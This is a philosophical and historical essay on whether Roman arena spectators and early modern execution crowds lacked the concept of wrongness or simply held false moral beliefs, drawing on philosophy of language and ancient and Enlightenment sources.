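Whether we seem to disagree with people who apply a moral word differently depends on what else they do with it. In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow quote Horgan and Timmons's list of the marks of moral vocabulary on Moral Twin Earth. The inhabitants use their words to reason about people's well-being, are normally disposed to act on those judgements, and treat them as especially important in deciding what to do. Elliott and Isserow contrast this with a planet where people call an action "right" only if it involves strenuous exercise and say that "obligatory" actions promote fat loss. Most of us would conclude that these people are talking about fitness. A Roman who judged the games with the same word he used to weigh his duties to his family is much more like the moral twin than like the fitness enthusiast.

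Philosophers dispute how much the thought experiment proves. Dogramaci has no firm intuition about whether ancient Egyptians and Aztecs would disagree over whether it is permissible to cut the heart out of a human sacrifice, and he points to experiments in which many people see no real disagreement between rival moral communities. Elliott and Isserow share the intuition that there is disagreement, but deny that it is evidence of a shared meaning. They argue that people whose attitudes conflict can genuinely disagree even if their words mean different things. If so, our strong sense that we disagree with the Roman does not show that he meant "right".

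Sinhababu's *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* avoids this difficulty by leaving out the second speaker. In one case, Grim Arc, an educated person fears that sex, class and race have had more influence than anyone's happiness on how her society uses moral words, and that they always will. Sinhababu expects readers to answer no when asked whether sexism and racism would then be right, although they would accept that water is XYZ if XYZ turned out to regulate the word "water". A Roman could have asked a similar question about the games. If he could know that Romans had always called the games right and still wonder whether they were right, his word did not just mean "what Romans call right".

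### Having a concept that one partly misunderstands

Tyler Burge gave the most influential argument that people can think with concepts they misunderstand. In *Individualism and the Mental* (1979), he described a patient who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it. The patient tells his doctor that the arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient gives up the belief and asks what is wrong with his thigh. Burge held that the patient had believed something false about arthritis. If he had been using a private concept that also covered ailments in the thigh, his belief would have been true and he would have had no reason to give it up.

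The patient's case bears directly on the charge against the Roman because the patient denied something that is nearly true by definition. He understood the concept imperfectly and also held a false belief with it, so both diagnoses fit him, and both could fit a Roman.

But the patient shares the concept of arthritis partly because he defers to doctors, who understand it better. A Roman at the games had no recognised experts on wrongness to defer to, and most of his neighbours may have agreed with him. Burge's later paper *Intellectual Norms and Foundations of Mind* (1986) gives a more helpful example, in which a man knows how everyone uses the word "sofa" but comes to suspect that sofas are really works of art or religious objects, not furniture for sitting on. His theory is false, but it is still about sofas, and he can propose ways of testing it. Someone can therefore question what a whole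 community takes to be obvious and still be talking about the same thing. So a dissenter like Seneca could share a concept with the crowd around him, and the crowd could be mistaken.

### How much error an interpreter may ascribe

A translator of the Roman's word has to decide whether he meant "right" and was mistaken, or meant something else and spoke truly. Philosophers often appeal here to the principle of charity. Neil Wilson, who named it in 1959, recommended the interpretation that makes as many of the speaker's statements true as possible.

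Suppose the Roman makes a hundred judgements with his word, and ninety-five would be correct if it meant "right". The other five praise the arena. A translator could make all hundred true by deciding that the word means "right, or else a customary public killing". If counting true statements were the only rule, translators could always invent such a concept, and nobody would ever make a moral mistake. Versions of the principle therefore include constraints, and a common one is to prefer concepts that mark reasonably natural divisions over ones stitched together to fit the data. Under that constraint, the simple translation "right" is better, even though it makes five of the judgements false. If it made ninety-five false, there would be little reason to translate the word as "right".

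David Lewis changed the emphasis from truth to rationality. On his version, an interpreter should ascribe the beliefs that make the most sense of a person's evidence and actions. This allows for larger errors, since a person can have good grounds for a false belief. The philosopher Robbie Williams used Lewis's version to explain how people with very different moral views can share the concept of wrongness. For illustration, he assumed that a person has this concept if she moves directly from judging an act wrong to blaming whoever did it, and that Kant's moral theory is true. His character Sally is a utilitarian, so many of her judgements are false, but she still means "wrong" because she reached her theory by considering cases and arguing with people she trusts. Another character, Suzy, treats failing to maximise happiness as wrong by definition, much as an unmarried man is by definition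 a bachelor. Williams held that there is no determinate answer to whether Suzy means "wrong".

Dogramaci replies that real people are mostly like Suzy. A diner who looks at a pork chop and thinks it fine to eat does not first consult a theory that permits it, and presumably most spectators at the arena didn't either. But a person can judge without conscious reasoning and still not be like Suzy, who treats the connection as a definition. The diner might hear an argument against eating pigs, understand it at once and give up meat. A spectator's response to an objection is therefore better evidence of what he meant than what he was thinking while he watched.

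### When two communities might both be speaking truly

Dogramaci defends a more radical use of charity, on which different moral communities have different moral concepts, and each community's concept is true of the things its members typically apply it to. An Aztec who calls cutting out a victim's heart permissible and an Egyptian who denies this may both be right. Dogramaci wants to protect moral knowledge. If *n* communities disagree and none has better evidence than the others, each has at most a one-in-*n* chance of being correct. They avoid this "moral lottery" if they are not contradicting one another.

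If this is correct, a Roman who called the games right may have been neither incompetent nor mistaken, like the New York jurors who called whales fish in the sense then common. People can still be mistaken within a community, because its members defer to one another and so share a concept. Dogramaci's example is a racist congressman, who does not have a private concept that makes him right. Whether the Roman was mistaken by our standards then depends on whether he and we belong to one community, and Dogramaci concedes that the boundaries are hard to specify. English took the words "just" and "cruel" from Latin, and people have been reading and arguing with Roman moralists for two thousand years, which is some reason to think that we do belong to the same community.

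Seneca is a harder problem for this view, which implies that if most Romans typically applied their word for "right" to the games, the word was true of the games and his condemnation of them was false. That makes the view a poor account of what Seneca was saying.

In *Good as Usual* (2025), Timothy Williamson also considers communities whose evaluative words differ in meaning, in reply to Sharon Street. Street had argued that if two communities' words for "good" refer to different properties, no standard independent of their attitudes can make one community's sense of the word better. According to Clarke-Doane's *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), Williamson replies that both communities may still be stating truths that hold independently of anyone's mind. They may also disagree about whose distinction is more natural, that is, whose better follows a real division in the world.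 So a person can hold that the Romans had a different concept without becoming a relativist about morality.

Clarke-Doane accepts this but thinks it does nothing to solve the practical problem. Even if the Roman and his critic knew everything about both the property that Romans call "right" and the one that English speakers call "right", they would still have to decide whether to release the captives, and they would still want opposite things. Learning that one of the properties is more natural wouldn't help either. Clarke-Doane borrows an example from Matti Eklund, in which two communities use "tasty" for different foods and one of them likes whatever contains a certain chemical element. Nobody would conclude that this community has better taste. So if the Romans did have a different concept, critics could no longer accuse them of saying something false but could still object to the killing.

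### Whether there is anything else to think about slavery

David Wiggins argued that people who work through the relevant considerations will find that "there is nothing else to think but that slavery is unjust and insupportable", just as there is nothing else to think but that seven and five make twelve. He knew that some people had thought otherwise about slavery, and remarked that some may also think that seven and five make eleven. He claimed that no tenable alternative exists, and that anyone who insists on one is giving up the point of view from which people can discuss such matters together.

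This does not require slavery's defenders to have lacked a moral concept. They could have misapplied one they had, just as a child who gets a sum wrong usually knows how to add. Bernard Williams objected that truths of this kind would need thick concepts that everyone shares, and that no such concepts exist. He gave the example of a group of boys who torture a cat and think it fun, and described them as not yet using the concept of cruelty.

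Diamond (2019), in *Reading Wittgenstein with Anscombe, Going On to Ethics*, points out that this does not follow. The same boys may call a teacher cruel and recognise the cruel villain in a film. People often avoid asking whether a word they freely apply to others also applies to what they are doing, and the avoidance may even indicate that they have the concept. The same point applies when the victims are human. A spectator who changes the subject when someone mentions cruelty may understand very well what the word would imply.

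Diamond also criticizes Wiggins's evidence. Wiggins had studied the British parliamentary debate of 1833 and found that slavery's supporters had no sustainable case. But everyone in that debate knew slavery in the West Indies was ending, and its supporters mainly wanted to delay abolition and secure compensation. Elsewhere, proslavery writers argued at length. They generally kept the notions of justice and respect for humanity but denied that these condemned slavery.

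Diamond believes some moral opinions are not merely false, because the thinking behind them has "gone off the rails". For her, a statement such as "all men are created equal" works like a road sign, warning people not to look for some essential nature that would make it just to enslave a group. Nir, in *Truth and the Limits of Ethical Thought*, interprets Diamond as holding that slavery's defenders had only the illusion of thinking about justice. On this interpretation, someone who says that slavery is just uses familiar words without giving them any determinate meaning.

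That is close to a charge of incompetence, and it is hard to reconcile with how people argued about slavery. Some defenders claimed that certain peoples were slaves by nature, and the Spanish friar Bartolomé de las Casas attacked the idea that anyone could identify a race of natural slaves. He could hardly have done so if the defenders' position had no content. Hertzberg (2020), in a review of *Reading Wittgenstein with Anscombe, Going On to Ethics*, suggests more simply that a defender of slavery might keep the idea of justice and fail to see that Black people come within it. He would then be applying justice too narrowly, which does not imply that his talk of justice was empty. Diamond herself notes that each side in the nineteenth century accused the other of following a false path, so we cannot tell from the accusation alone whose thinking had failed.

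### Lacking "wrong" and lacking a newer concept

A person can have the concept of wrongness and still lack a more specific concept that would have helped. In *Moral Articulation*, Matthew Congdon studies how people form new moral concepts, such as genocide and sexual harassment, to express experiences they had no adequate words for. A symposium on the book in Syndicate discusses Carmita Wood, whose boss kissed her against her will. In the 1970s she joined a group of women who compared similar experiences and settled on the term "sexual harassment". It covered more kinds of behaviour than alternatives such as "sexual coercion".

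Wood knew that something was wrong before she had the term for it. The new concept let her and others see separate incidents as one kind of wrong and complain about it publicly. In the same symposium, the philosopher Linh Mac distinguishes cases like this from those in which suitable words exist but do not come to mind. The distinction matters for historical evidence because someone may have known a word that does not appear in his letters.

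A Roman lacked some modern moral concepts, such as that of a crime against humanity, and this may have made it easier for him to treat each killing as a separate event with its own excuse. This explains how he could have overlooked a wrong, but it does not show that he had no idea of wrongness.

It is less clear how much new concepts change old ones. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams holds that fundamental moral concepts such as justice and dignity have always been available in principle, and that people misinterpreted them or failed to act on them. Congdon rejects the idea of an unchanging core and thinks that new concepts can reshape even what it is to live a good human life. According to Mac's account of Congdon's view, the concept of sexual harassment also changed related concepts such as coercion. If enough related concepts changed, the concept "wrong" might itself have shifted between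 Roman times and the present. The examples support gradual change better than a complete break, because in each one people used their existing moral concepts to recognise that they needed a new one.

The best case that a past society lacked a thin moral concept comes from early Greece. Smyth argues in *Socratic Reductionism in Ethics* that Greeks before Socrates had many thick concepts of virtue but no fully general concept for judging what is right, all things considered. Even *agathos*, usually translated as "good", meant being brave, skilful, successful and rich. When Socrates asks Meno what virtue is, Meno lists separate virtues for men, women, children, old people and slaves. Smyth thinks Socrates helped create the general concepts that later philosophers took for granted.

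This may be right about early Greece, but it offers little support for the claim that Romans who watched the arena lacked moral concepts. Seneca wrote more than four centuries after Socrates and knew Greek philosophy well. Uneducated spectators left few writings, so their concepts are harder to establish. But even people who judge only with thick concepts can condemn an act as unjust or shameful, so Romans who had only those concepts could still have condemned the games.

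### Signs of competence

These theories suggest that the most obvious historical evidence that a speaker meant "wrong" is his correct use of the word in other cases. Horgan and Timmons's marks of moral vocabulary and the principle of charity both make his many ordinary judgements important evidence about his few appalling ones. If a spectator condemned bribery, ingratitude and the murder of a guest, there is good reason to translate his word as "wrong". But those judgements would also fit a narrower concept, "wrong to do to one of us". His judgements about the excluded people are more revealing. If he thought it wrong to cheat a gladiator of his prize money, his concept evidently applied to gladiators.

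Someone can repeat correct verdicts by rote, so it also helps to know whether he reasoned with the concept. A competent person can say what makes an act wrong, draw conclusions about blame or compensation, and notice when two of his judgements conflict. Foot explains why the content of the reasons matters, since appeals to harm or desert are intelligible in a way that an appeal to even numbers is not. Good reasoning does not exclude the narrower concept either, because a person can reason well about what members of his own group owe one another. It is also weak evidence of why he approved of a practice, since he may have found the reasons afterwards.

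It is hard to say that an endorser who understood his critics lacked their concept. If he could state their objection in terms they would have accepted, and reply to that objection, he could at least entertain the thought that the practice was wrong. Yet people can understand a concept that they refuse to use. Diamond discusses Oscar Wilde's remark that "blasphemous" was not a word of his, although Wilde obviously knew what it meant. Understanding critics is therefore better evidence that the endorser had their concept than that he meant the same thing by "right" as they did. Failure to understand them is even weaker evidence that he lacked the concept, because anger and self-interest make people poor listeners.

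Excuses are useful evidence for the reason Diamond gives in the case of the cat. People rarely explain why it is all right to eat bread, so if they explain why it is all right to kill a man in front of a crowd, they have probably noticed that the killing needs a justification. But an excuse may be meant for someone else. A slaveholder who saw nothing to excuse might still have offered arguments to win over foreign readers, so excuses in diaries and private letters carry more weight. A lack of excuses proves very little, since many people never had to answer an objection.

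The strongest evidence that people so mistaken could still mean "wrong" is probably a change of mind that did not require learning a new concept. Burge's patient corrected himself as soon as the doctor gave him one piece of information, which suggests that they had been talking about the same disease. Similarly, a spectator who saw a victim's face up close might have stopped approving of the games and said that he had been wrong about them, as we would expect if he had held a false belief. However, he could have been reinterpreting his past, and people who change their minds may not be typical of those who never do. Wood's case also shows that someone can need a new concept without having lacked the concept "wrong".

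A spectator would be most likely to lack the concept of wrongness if he also applied "wrong" erratically to theft and broken promises, could not see what anyone might object to in a killing, and had to learn the word from examples, as a child does, before any argument or new fact could affect him.

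## What spectators at the arena and the scaffold thought

Very few of the people who cheered at the arena or the scaffold left any record of their reasons. Historians can often establish that people came to watch, and sometimes that they enjoyed it, but rarely that they judged the killing permissible. A person can enjoy watching a killing without judging it permissible. Augustine's *Confessions* describes Alypius, a law student in fourth-century Rome who detested gladiatorial shows until some friends dragged him to one. He kept his eyes shut until a roar from the crowd made him look. The sight of blood intoxicated him, he shouted with everyone else, and afterwards he came back and brought others.

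Alypius had condemned the shows before he went, nobody had argued for them to him, and Augustine does not say that he ever came to think them right, though a spectator sitting nearby would have taken him for an endorser. Augustine was a bishop who told the story to show that people should trust God and not their own willpower, so he had a motive to make Alypius's fall dramatic. But he was also a close friend of Alypius and probably heard the story from him.

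People could also support the shows without enjoying them. Roman politicians paid for games to win popularity, and Cicero advised in *On Duties* that men of sound judgement should provide them if the people insisted, "even if they do not like the idea". Staying away is also weak evidence that someone disapproved. The biographer Suetonius, who is included in Bates College's *Primary Sources for Gladiatorial Games*, wrote that the emperor Tiberius seldom went to shows because he feared being asked for a favour.

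### Who died in the arena

The Romans believed their first gladiators were slaves who fought to the death at an aristocrat's funeral in 264 BC, according to the Cambridge School Classics Project's *Conscripts and volunteers*. Later gladiators were mostly slaves, prisoners of war and condemned criminals, though some free men volunteered. Slaves counted as property, and McElduff (2018), in *Spectacles in the Roman World*, notes that the law classed gladiators with actors, prostitutes and pimps as *infamis*, people disgraced because they sold their bodies for a living. Many gladiators survived their fights, and the crowd could ask for a loser to be spared if he had fought well. The convicts Seneca saw at midday had no chance of being spared, because the organisers made each winner fight again until he died.

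These deaths were justified in different ways. Convicts were being punished, captives had lost a war, slaves belonged to owners who could sell them to a trainer, and volunteers had sworn an oath. A spectator who defended the shows as punishment was therefore defending only the deaths of convicts. The Christian writer Tertullian made this point around AD 200 in *On the Shows*. He agreed that the guilty should be punished, but he objected that decent people should not enjoy it, that courts sometimes convict the innocent, and that owners sold innocent men to be gladiators.

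Organisers also turned some executions into theatre. Coleman's *Fatal Charades* (1990) is a study of convicts whom the Romans punished in dramatic roles. Its opening examples come from Tertullian, who said he had seen one person burned to death as Hercules and another castrated as the god Attis. Humiliation may have been part of the sentence, but a plot and a costume also made the punishment more entertaining without making it more deserved. This is some evidence that organisers expected the audience to want more than justice.

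### What Romans said in favour of the shows

In the *Tusculan Disputations* (45 BC), Cicero used gladiators to argue that training can teach people to bear pain. He called them ruined men or barbarians, but said they would rather take a blow than avoid it shamefully, and that even mediocre ones never groan. He acknowledged that some people found the shows cruel and inhuman, and he was inclined to agree about the shows of his own time. But he thought that in the days when convicted criminals fought to the death, no sight could have been a stronger lesson in facing pain and death. The historian Edward Gibbon remarked in a footnote that Cicero "faintly censures the abuse, and warmly defends the use" of the shows.

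This defence works only if the fighters are guilty and watching them does people good. Cicero did not claim that killing men for amusement was acceptable. He stated the critics' objection fairly and answered it, so he evidently understood it. The passage also shows that critics existed by 45 BC, though hardly anything they wrote survives. The Cambridge School Classics Project says that hardly any contemporaries questioned the morality of the combats. That fairly describes the surviving texts, but the critics Cicero had in mind may have been more numerous than the texts suggest.

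Pliny the Younger gave a similar defence in his *Panegyric*, a speech of thanks to the emperor Trajan in AD 100. He praised Trajan for a show that roused men to scorn death rather than making them soft, since even slaves and criminals showed a love of glory and a desire to win. Pliny was flattering an emperor, and *Pulchrum spectaculum* (2013), a study of the speech's account of Trajan's public punishment of informers, argues that this account raised Trajan almost to the level of the gods. But flattery is still useful evidence of what an audience believed, because a competent flatterer chooses reasons that his listeners will accept.

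One of Pliny the Younger's letters is better evidence of his own opinion. His friend Maximus had promised a gladiatorial show to Verona, the home town of Maximus's late wife. Pliny told Maximus that he owed her memory some public work or spectacle, and that gladiators were especially suitable for a funeral. He added that the people had asked so unanimously that refusing would have seemed harsh, and that Maximus had shown a great spirit by giving so generously. Pliny was sorry that the panthers Maximus had bought did not arrive in time, but he did not mention the men who fought.

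When Cicero wrote to congratulate his friend Atticus on buying a troop of gladiators who fought superbly and could have earned back their cost in two shows, he was praising a good investment. Pliny, by contrast, was clearly using moral language to endorse Maximus's show as a good deed, so we can't clear him of moral error by saying that he only meant the show was enjoyable. But he apparently never asked whether the killing needed a justification. He considered what Maximus owed his wife and the people of Verona, but not what anyone might owe the gladiators.

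The imaginary spectator in Seneca's Letter 7 justifies the killing by pointing to the victim's crimes. Ancient moralists often invented such speakers to raise objections they wanted to answer. In the Latin text that *Beware of cruelty. Seneca, Epistles 1.7.3-5* (2020) prints, Seneca grants that the victim deserved to suffer, but a University of Arizona translation has a question instead, "did he deserve to suffer this?" If the Latin punctuation is right, Seneca made the same concession as Tertullian. The two men disagreed about almost everything else, but both thought they had to answer the excuse that the victims deserved it, so real spectators probably used that excuse.

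The abridged translation of *Epistles 7* in Seneca (1998) leaves out this exchange and keeps the shouting, which makes the crowd look as if it had no reasons. But even the shouts contain judgements. The spectators accuse one man of cowardice, asking why he runs so timidly onto the sword, why he kills with so little daring, and why he is so unwilling to die.

In one of the cries Seneca reports, the spectators want men's throats cut during the interval so that there will be something to watch. Nicolaus of Damascus, a Greek historian, similarly described Romans who brought gladiators in after dinner and applauded when one of them had his throat cut. If these reports are accurate, some Romans came close to approving of killing purely for recreation. But Seneca was hostile to the spectators, Nicolaus was an outsider describing Roman excesses, and people who shout for blood in a crowd may not have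 considered whether the killing is right.

### Cruelty, pity and the elephants

Romans had words for most of the moral ideas that a modern critic would use against the arena. The table lists some of these words and what Roman writers applied them to.

| Latin | Meaning | Applied to | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *crudele*, *inhumanum* | cruel, inhuman | The shows, in the view of some contemporaries | Cicero |
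| *turpiter* | shamefully | Avoiding a blow, which trained gladiators refuse to do | Cicero |
| *misericordia* | pity | The crowd's feeling for elephants | Cicero |
| *meruit* | deserved | A robber's suffering at the midday show | Seneca |
| *homicidia* | murders | The midday killings | Seneca |
| *durum* | harsh | Refusing to give the people a show | Pliny the Younger |
| *magnus animus* | a great spirit | Giving the show generously | Pliny the Younger |
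| *scelus* | crime | The gladiatorial contest | Augustine |

The critics and defenders used the same vocabulary but applied it to different people. Pliny worried about being harsh to the citizens of Verona, while Seneca worried about the murder of convicts.

The best evidence about an ordinary crowd comes from the games that Pompey gave in 55 BC to open his theatre. Cicero attended and described them in a letter to his friend Marius, which Latinitium prints in Latin and English. He asked what pleasure a cultivated man could take in seeing a powerful beast tear a weak man apart or a spear pierce a splendid animal. That sounds more like distaste than moral condemnation. The elephants appeared on the last day, and the crowd took no pleasure in them. People felt pity, and a belief spread that elephants have some *societas*, or fellowship, with the human race.

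Later writers made the scene more dramatic. Pliny the Elder, more than a century afterwards, wrote that the spectators burst into tears and cursed Pompey. Cassius Dio, later still, reported a story that the elephants had raised their trunks to heaven in protest, because their drivers had sworn before the voyage from Africa that the animals would not be harmed. Dio did not know whether to believe the story, but it would have meant little to people who did not think it wrong to break an oath to an elephant.

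None of these accounts mentions any pity among the crowd for the men who fought the elephants. Pliny the Elder said that the men were Gaetulians, from North Africa, and Seneca called them criminals. One explanation is that the spectators understood pity and cruelty but did not apply these concepts to foreigners and convicts. That would be a strange restriction, since they did apply them to elephants. Another explanation is that the spectators thought the men deserved to be there, while the elephants had done nothing wrong. In that case, they may have applied their moral concepts to everyone but held false beliefs about what some people deserved. Either way, the crowd's pity for the elephants is hard to reconcile with the idea that they could not recognise cruelty.

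Crowds could also object to the deaths of men. Dio reports that when Julius Caesar gave enormous games in 46 BC, people blamed him for the number killed and said he was reminding the populace of their own sufferings in the civil war. According to Dio, they complained much more about the cost of the games.

Seneca came closest to what is now the settled moral view of the arena. In Letter 95, *On the Usefulness of Basic Principles*, he complained that man, who should be sacred to man, "is now slaughtered for jest and sport". A 2024 column in *The Spectator*'s *Ancient and modern* series argues that he objected to what the shows did to the audience, not to what they did to the victims. Letter 7 supports this reading, but Letter 95 does not. However, Seneca also condemns elaborate sauces and late nights in Letter 95 about as forcefully, so a Roman reader could have dismissed the remark about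 killing as another complaint about the habits of the time.

In the same letter, Seneca said that his contemporaries had forgotten what was honourable and that philosophy had to root out "a deep-seated belief in wrong ideas". This is very close to saying that they held false moral beliefs. His statement is weaker evidence than it might be, because he was a Stoic, and Stoics thought that vice in general came from false judgements.

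Greek critics likewise assumed that their listeners had the concepts they needed. According to Lucian, when the Athenians were considering gladiatorial shows, the philosopher Demonax told them that they must first destroy their altar of Pity. His remark makes sense only if the Athenians already knew that pity counted against the shows. The orator Dio Chrysostom's objection had less to do with the victims. In a speech quoted in BCcampus' *The Spread of the Munera Outside Rome*, he was especially shocked that the Athenians let men die in the theatre of Dionysus, among the seats of the priests. He also reported that a philosopher who rebuked the Athenians made them so angry that he had to leave the city, though their anger does not show whether they had understood him.

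### What the gladiator meant to those who watched

Modern historians have tried to explain how the same people could both despise and admire gladiators. The historian Egon Flaig, whom the Cambridge School Classics Project quotes, argued that in the arena, outcasts and criminals acted out Roman values such as discipline, obedience and defiance of death. BCcampus similarly notes that the Romans expected *virtus*, meaning strength and courage, of both an ideal man and a gladiator. Their contempt is evident in Cicero, who used "gladiator" as an insult for his enemies Catiline, Clodius and Mark Antony (Cairo 2023, *In ludo gladiatorio*).

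Carlin Barton, a historian of Roman emotions, developed the most ambitious explanation in a 1989 article and in *Savage Miracles* (1994). It begins with the gladiator's oath. First Things' *Sacramentum* quotes her as saying that he swore to endure burning, binding, beating and death by the sword. She argued that even if he had no choice about fighting, the oath made his fate a point of honour, so he could redeem himself by accepting it. She compared him to a sacrificial animal, which the Romans led to the altar on a slack rope so that it would not seem to be dragged. First Things' *Gladiatorial sacrifice* quotes her comparing him to Decius Mus, a general who offered the gods his life in return for victory.

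On this account, spectators admired a man who met a forced death as if he had chosen it. That would explain why the crowd Seneca described was annoyed by victims who did not die willingly, and why Cicero noticed whether a gladiator drew back his neck. According to *Savage Miracles* in First Things, Barton also thought that Romans identified with defeated and humiliated heroes, including gladiators. If so, at least some spectators did not regard gladiators as less than human.

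Barton's account fits trained gladiators much better than convicts whom organisers pushed unarmed into the arena. It does not show that people came mainly for the honour. A compulsory oath is a poor substitute for consent, although Romans may sincerely have treated it as enough. Christian writers, including the poet Prudentius in a passage that Méditerranées prints in French, also called the shows human sacrifice. But they wanted to make pagan religion look murderous, so they should not count as independent support for Barton.

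Other scholars put less weight on what the arena meant. Garrett Fagan applied modern crowd psychology to the spectators, and Georg Oesterdiekhoff treated their enjoyment as evidence of an earlier stage of moral development.

The Romans' admiration for gladiators helps with the question of whether their moral concepts were restricted in scope. They plainly applied moral concepts to gladiators, since calling a man brave or cowardly treats him as someone who can act well or badly. But they mostly judged what gladiators did, and seldom what others did to them. A person could think that a gladiator had a duty to die well and never wonder whether anyone had a duty not to kill him. This is a large gap in how that person used the concept of duty, but it does not show that they lacked the concept.

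Educated Romans show most of the signs of competence with moral concepts. They condemned cruelty elsewhere and gave recognisably moral reasons, and Cicero answered the critics of the games. Of the five ways of approving of the games, the texts best support the one that treats the killing as a punishment or a lesson and not merely as recreation. Pliny's letter is closer to unreflective approval. The surviving texts don't contain a single endorser who says that the victims were persons like himself, that they were killed only for entertainment, and that this was acceptable.

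The evidence of what ordinary spectators thought is much weaker. Nearly all of it comes from educated men who looked down on the crowd, or from Christians who thought the shows were idolatrous. Both groups had reasons to exaggerate the crowd's bloodlust, but no obvious reason to invent its pity for the elephants.

### Damiens and the people who watched him die

Early modern executions differed from killings in the arena because everyone who died on the scaffold had been sentenced, so spectators could defend the whole event as punishment. It is difficult to explain how they could think that any crime deserved so much pain.

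In 1757, the judges sentenced Damiens to the same kind of death as François Ravaillac, who had murdered Henri IV in 1610. The executioners tore his flesh with red-hot pincers, burned the hand that had held the knife, and poured molten lead and boiling oil into the wounds. They then harnessed horses to his limbs. The horses could not pull him apart, so the judges eventually allowed the executioners to cut through the joints.

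The *Gazette d'Amsterdam* reported that the spectators were edified by the elderly priest who comforted Damiens. An officer of the watch named Bouton recorded that Damiens asked the executioners to pray for him and not to swear. Casanova wrote that he had to look away and cover his ears, while the women beside him did not move. He published nothing about the execution at the time and wrote his memoirs decades later, so he may have embellished the details.

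Another account suggests that attending an execution reveals little about what a spectator thought of it. Madame du Hausset, a lady's maid to Louis XV's mistress, described a financier's wife who hired a window and played cards there until the execution began. When someone told the king, he covered his eyes and called her vile. Du Hausset had heard that women like her went to show their devotion to him. If that is true, the card player may have had no opinion about the punishment and only misjudged what would please the king.

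The crowd at Ravaillac's execution gave much clearer signs of approval. According to contemporary reports, people refused to join in the customary prayer for him because they thought he did not deserve it. When one of the horses pulling Ravaillac apart tired, a man offered his own, and afterwards people attacked the body with knives and sticks. Their refusal to pray shows that they normally recognised some duty to a dying criminal and thought Ravaillac had forfeited it.

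Crowds also had views about when a punishment went too far. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), Michel Foucault recounts how a hangman in late seventeenth-century Avignon bungled a murderer's execution so badly that the spectators stoned the hangman and rescued the prisoner. They had presumably come to see the murderer hang, so they seem to have accepted his execution but not what the hangman did to him. That distinction is hard to draw without some grasp of cruelty.

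### Arguments about cruel punishment

Michel de Montaigne, a French magistrate and essayist, had already condemned such punishments in the sixteenth century. In *Of Cruelty*, he called cruelty the worst vice and said that even in justice, anything beyond a simple death seemed to him pure cruelty. He proposed that authorities who wanted to frighten the public should mutilate criminals' bodies after death. In Rome, he had seen executioners strangle a notorious robber named Catena. The crowd showed no emotion, but when the executioners began to quarter the corpse, people cried out at every blow.

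The spectators evidently felt pity, though it was misplaced, since Catena could no longer feel anything. Montaigne also described soldiers in the French civil wars who tortured people just to enjoy their agony. He said he could hardly have believed such people existed if he had not seen them. He thought magistrates who inflicted cruel sentences were cruel too, but only the soldiers, who killed for fun, struck him as almost incomprehensible.

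A century later, the English Bill of Rights (1689) prohibited "cruel and unusual punishments". People at the time connected the clause with Titus Oates, whose lies about a Catholic plot had sent innocent men to their deaths. A court had sentenced him in 1685 to severe whippings, life imprisonment and a yearly spell in the pillory. Some members of the House of Lords protested in 1689 that this sentence was cruel and had no precedent. Yet English courts went on sentencing male traitors to hanging, drawing and quartering, and the law allowed women to be burned at the stake until 1790.

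"Cruel" in this clause may have meant something narrower than it does today, perhaps "harsher than law and custom allowed." Or it may have had its ordinary meaning, and lawmakers failed to apply it to penalties they had grown up with. The word "unusual" gives some support to the narrower reading, at least as an account of what the clause banned. It is weaker evidence of what people meant by "cruel" in conversation, and Montaigne had applied the French word to customary punishments a hundred years earlier.

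In *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764), the Milanese writer Cesare Beccaria argued against torture and the death penalty. He held that punishment exists to prevent further crimes, and that any severity beyond what this requires is unjust. He thought certain punishment deterred people more than cruel punishment, because people get used to cruelty. After a century of breaking men on the wheel, he wrote, the wheel frightens people no more than prison once did. He found it absurd for a state that forbids murder to commit one in public to discourage it. He also said that executions entertained most spectators and moved some to pity mixed with scorn, rather than inspiring the fear they were meant to.

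Most of these arguments relied on consistency, on a purpose that defenders of harsh punishment shared, and on claims about what deters people, and did not require readers to adopt a new concept of wrongness. Someone who had supported the wheel as a deterrent could learn that it did not deter and change his mind.

Pierre-François Muyart de Vouglans, a French criminal lawyer, published a refutation of Beccaria in 1767. He defended judicial torture and severe penalties as long-established practices that society needed for its protection. Beccaria had hoped to produce a gentle shudder in sensitive readers. Muyart replied that he had as much sensibility as anyone but had felt no such shudder, so his fibres must be less slack than those of modern writers on crime.

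Muyart is a good example of a competent endorser. He knew the critics' case in detail, replied to it, and tried to show that severity was necessary. He made his remark about the shudder to mock an appeal to feeling, not to deny that suffering matters, though it could be a sign of callousness. He held that the benefits to society outweigh or justify the pain, so he could accept that torturing a person is pro tanto wrong. His mistakes would then be about what torture achieves, what criminals deserve and how much suffering a state may inflict for the sake of order.

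Not everyone in the square may have shared his reasoning. He was a professional lawyer with an interest in defending the system he practised in, and he had to produce arguments because Beccaria had attacked it. But the refusal to pray for Ravaillac and the rescue in Avignon show that people without legal training also distinguished between what a criminal deserved and what he did not.

### Why these punishments ended

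If spectators lacked the concept of cruelty, they or their descendants must have acquired it before public torture disappeared. Three influential historians have explained why it disappeared, and none of their explanations requires anyone to have acquired the concept.

In *The Spectacle of Suffering* (1984), Pieter Spierenburg studied executions in early modern Europe, mainly through Amsterdam's court records. He argued that rulers of insecure states needed to display their power, and that this need declined as states became more stable. Over the same period, members of the elite gradually came to find the sight of suffering unpleasant and to identify with the people on the scaffold, and the feeling later spread to other classes. Some mutilating punishments were already declining in the seventeenth century, long before Beccaria wrote.

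Foucault was suspicious of the idea that public executions ended because people had become more humane. He saw an execution like that of Damiens as a political ritual in which the sovereign, injured by the crime, answered with overwhelming force on the criminal's body. The ritual was risky because the crowd might take the criminal's side. He thought reformers wanted to make punishment more effective rather than to reduce it. They sought a form that was more regular and reached further into people's lives, and the prison provided it.

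Lynn Hunt, in *Inventing Human Rights* (2007), gave more weight to empathy. She argued that eighteenth-century readers of novels such as Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* and Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Julie* learned to imagine the inner lives of people unlike themselves, including servants. She also argued that people came to think of bodies as separate and private. They had once seen pain on the scaffold as belonging partly to the community and helping to repair it after a crime, but they came to see it as belonging to the person who suffered it.

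Spierenburg and Foucault disagree partly about timing. A slow decline that began in the seventeenth century fits poorly with Foucault's account of a fairly abrupt change, though it does not refute his claim that prisons served new forms of power. It is also somewhat hard for Hunt to explain, because *Pamela* appeared only in 1740. Her explanation may work better for the campaigns of the 1760s to 1780s than for the whole decline. Even in that period, many people who wept over novels continued to defend harsh punishments, and most people in the crowd did not read novels.

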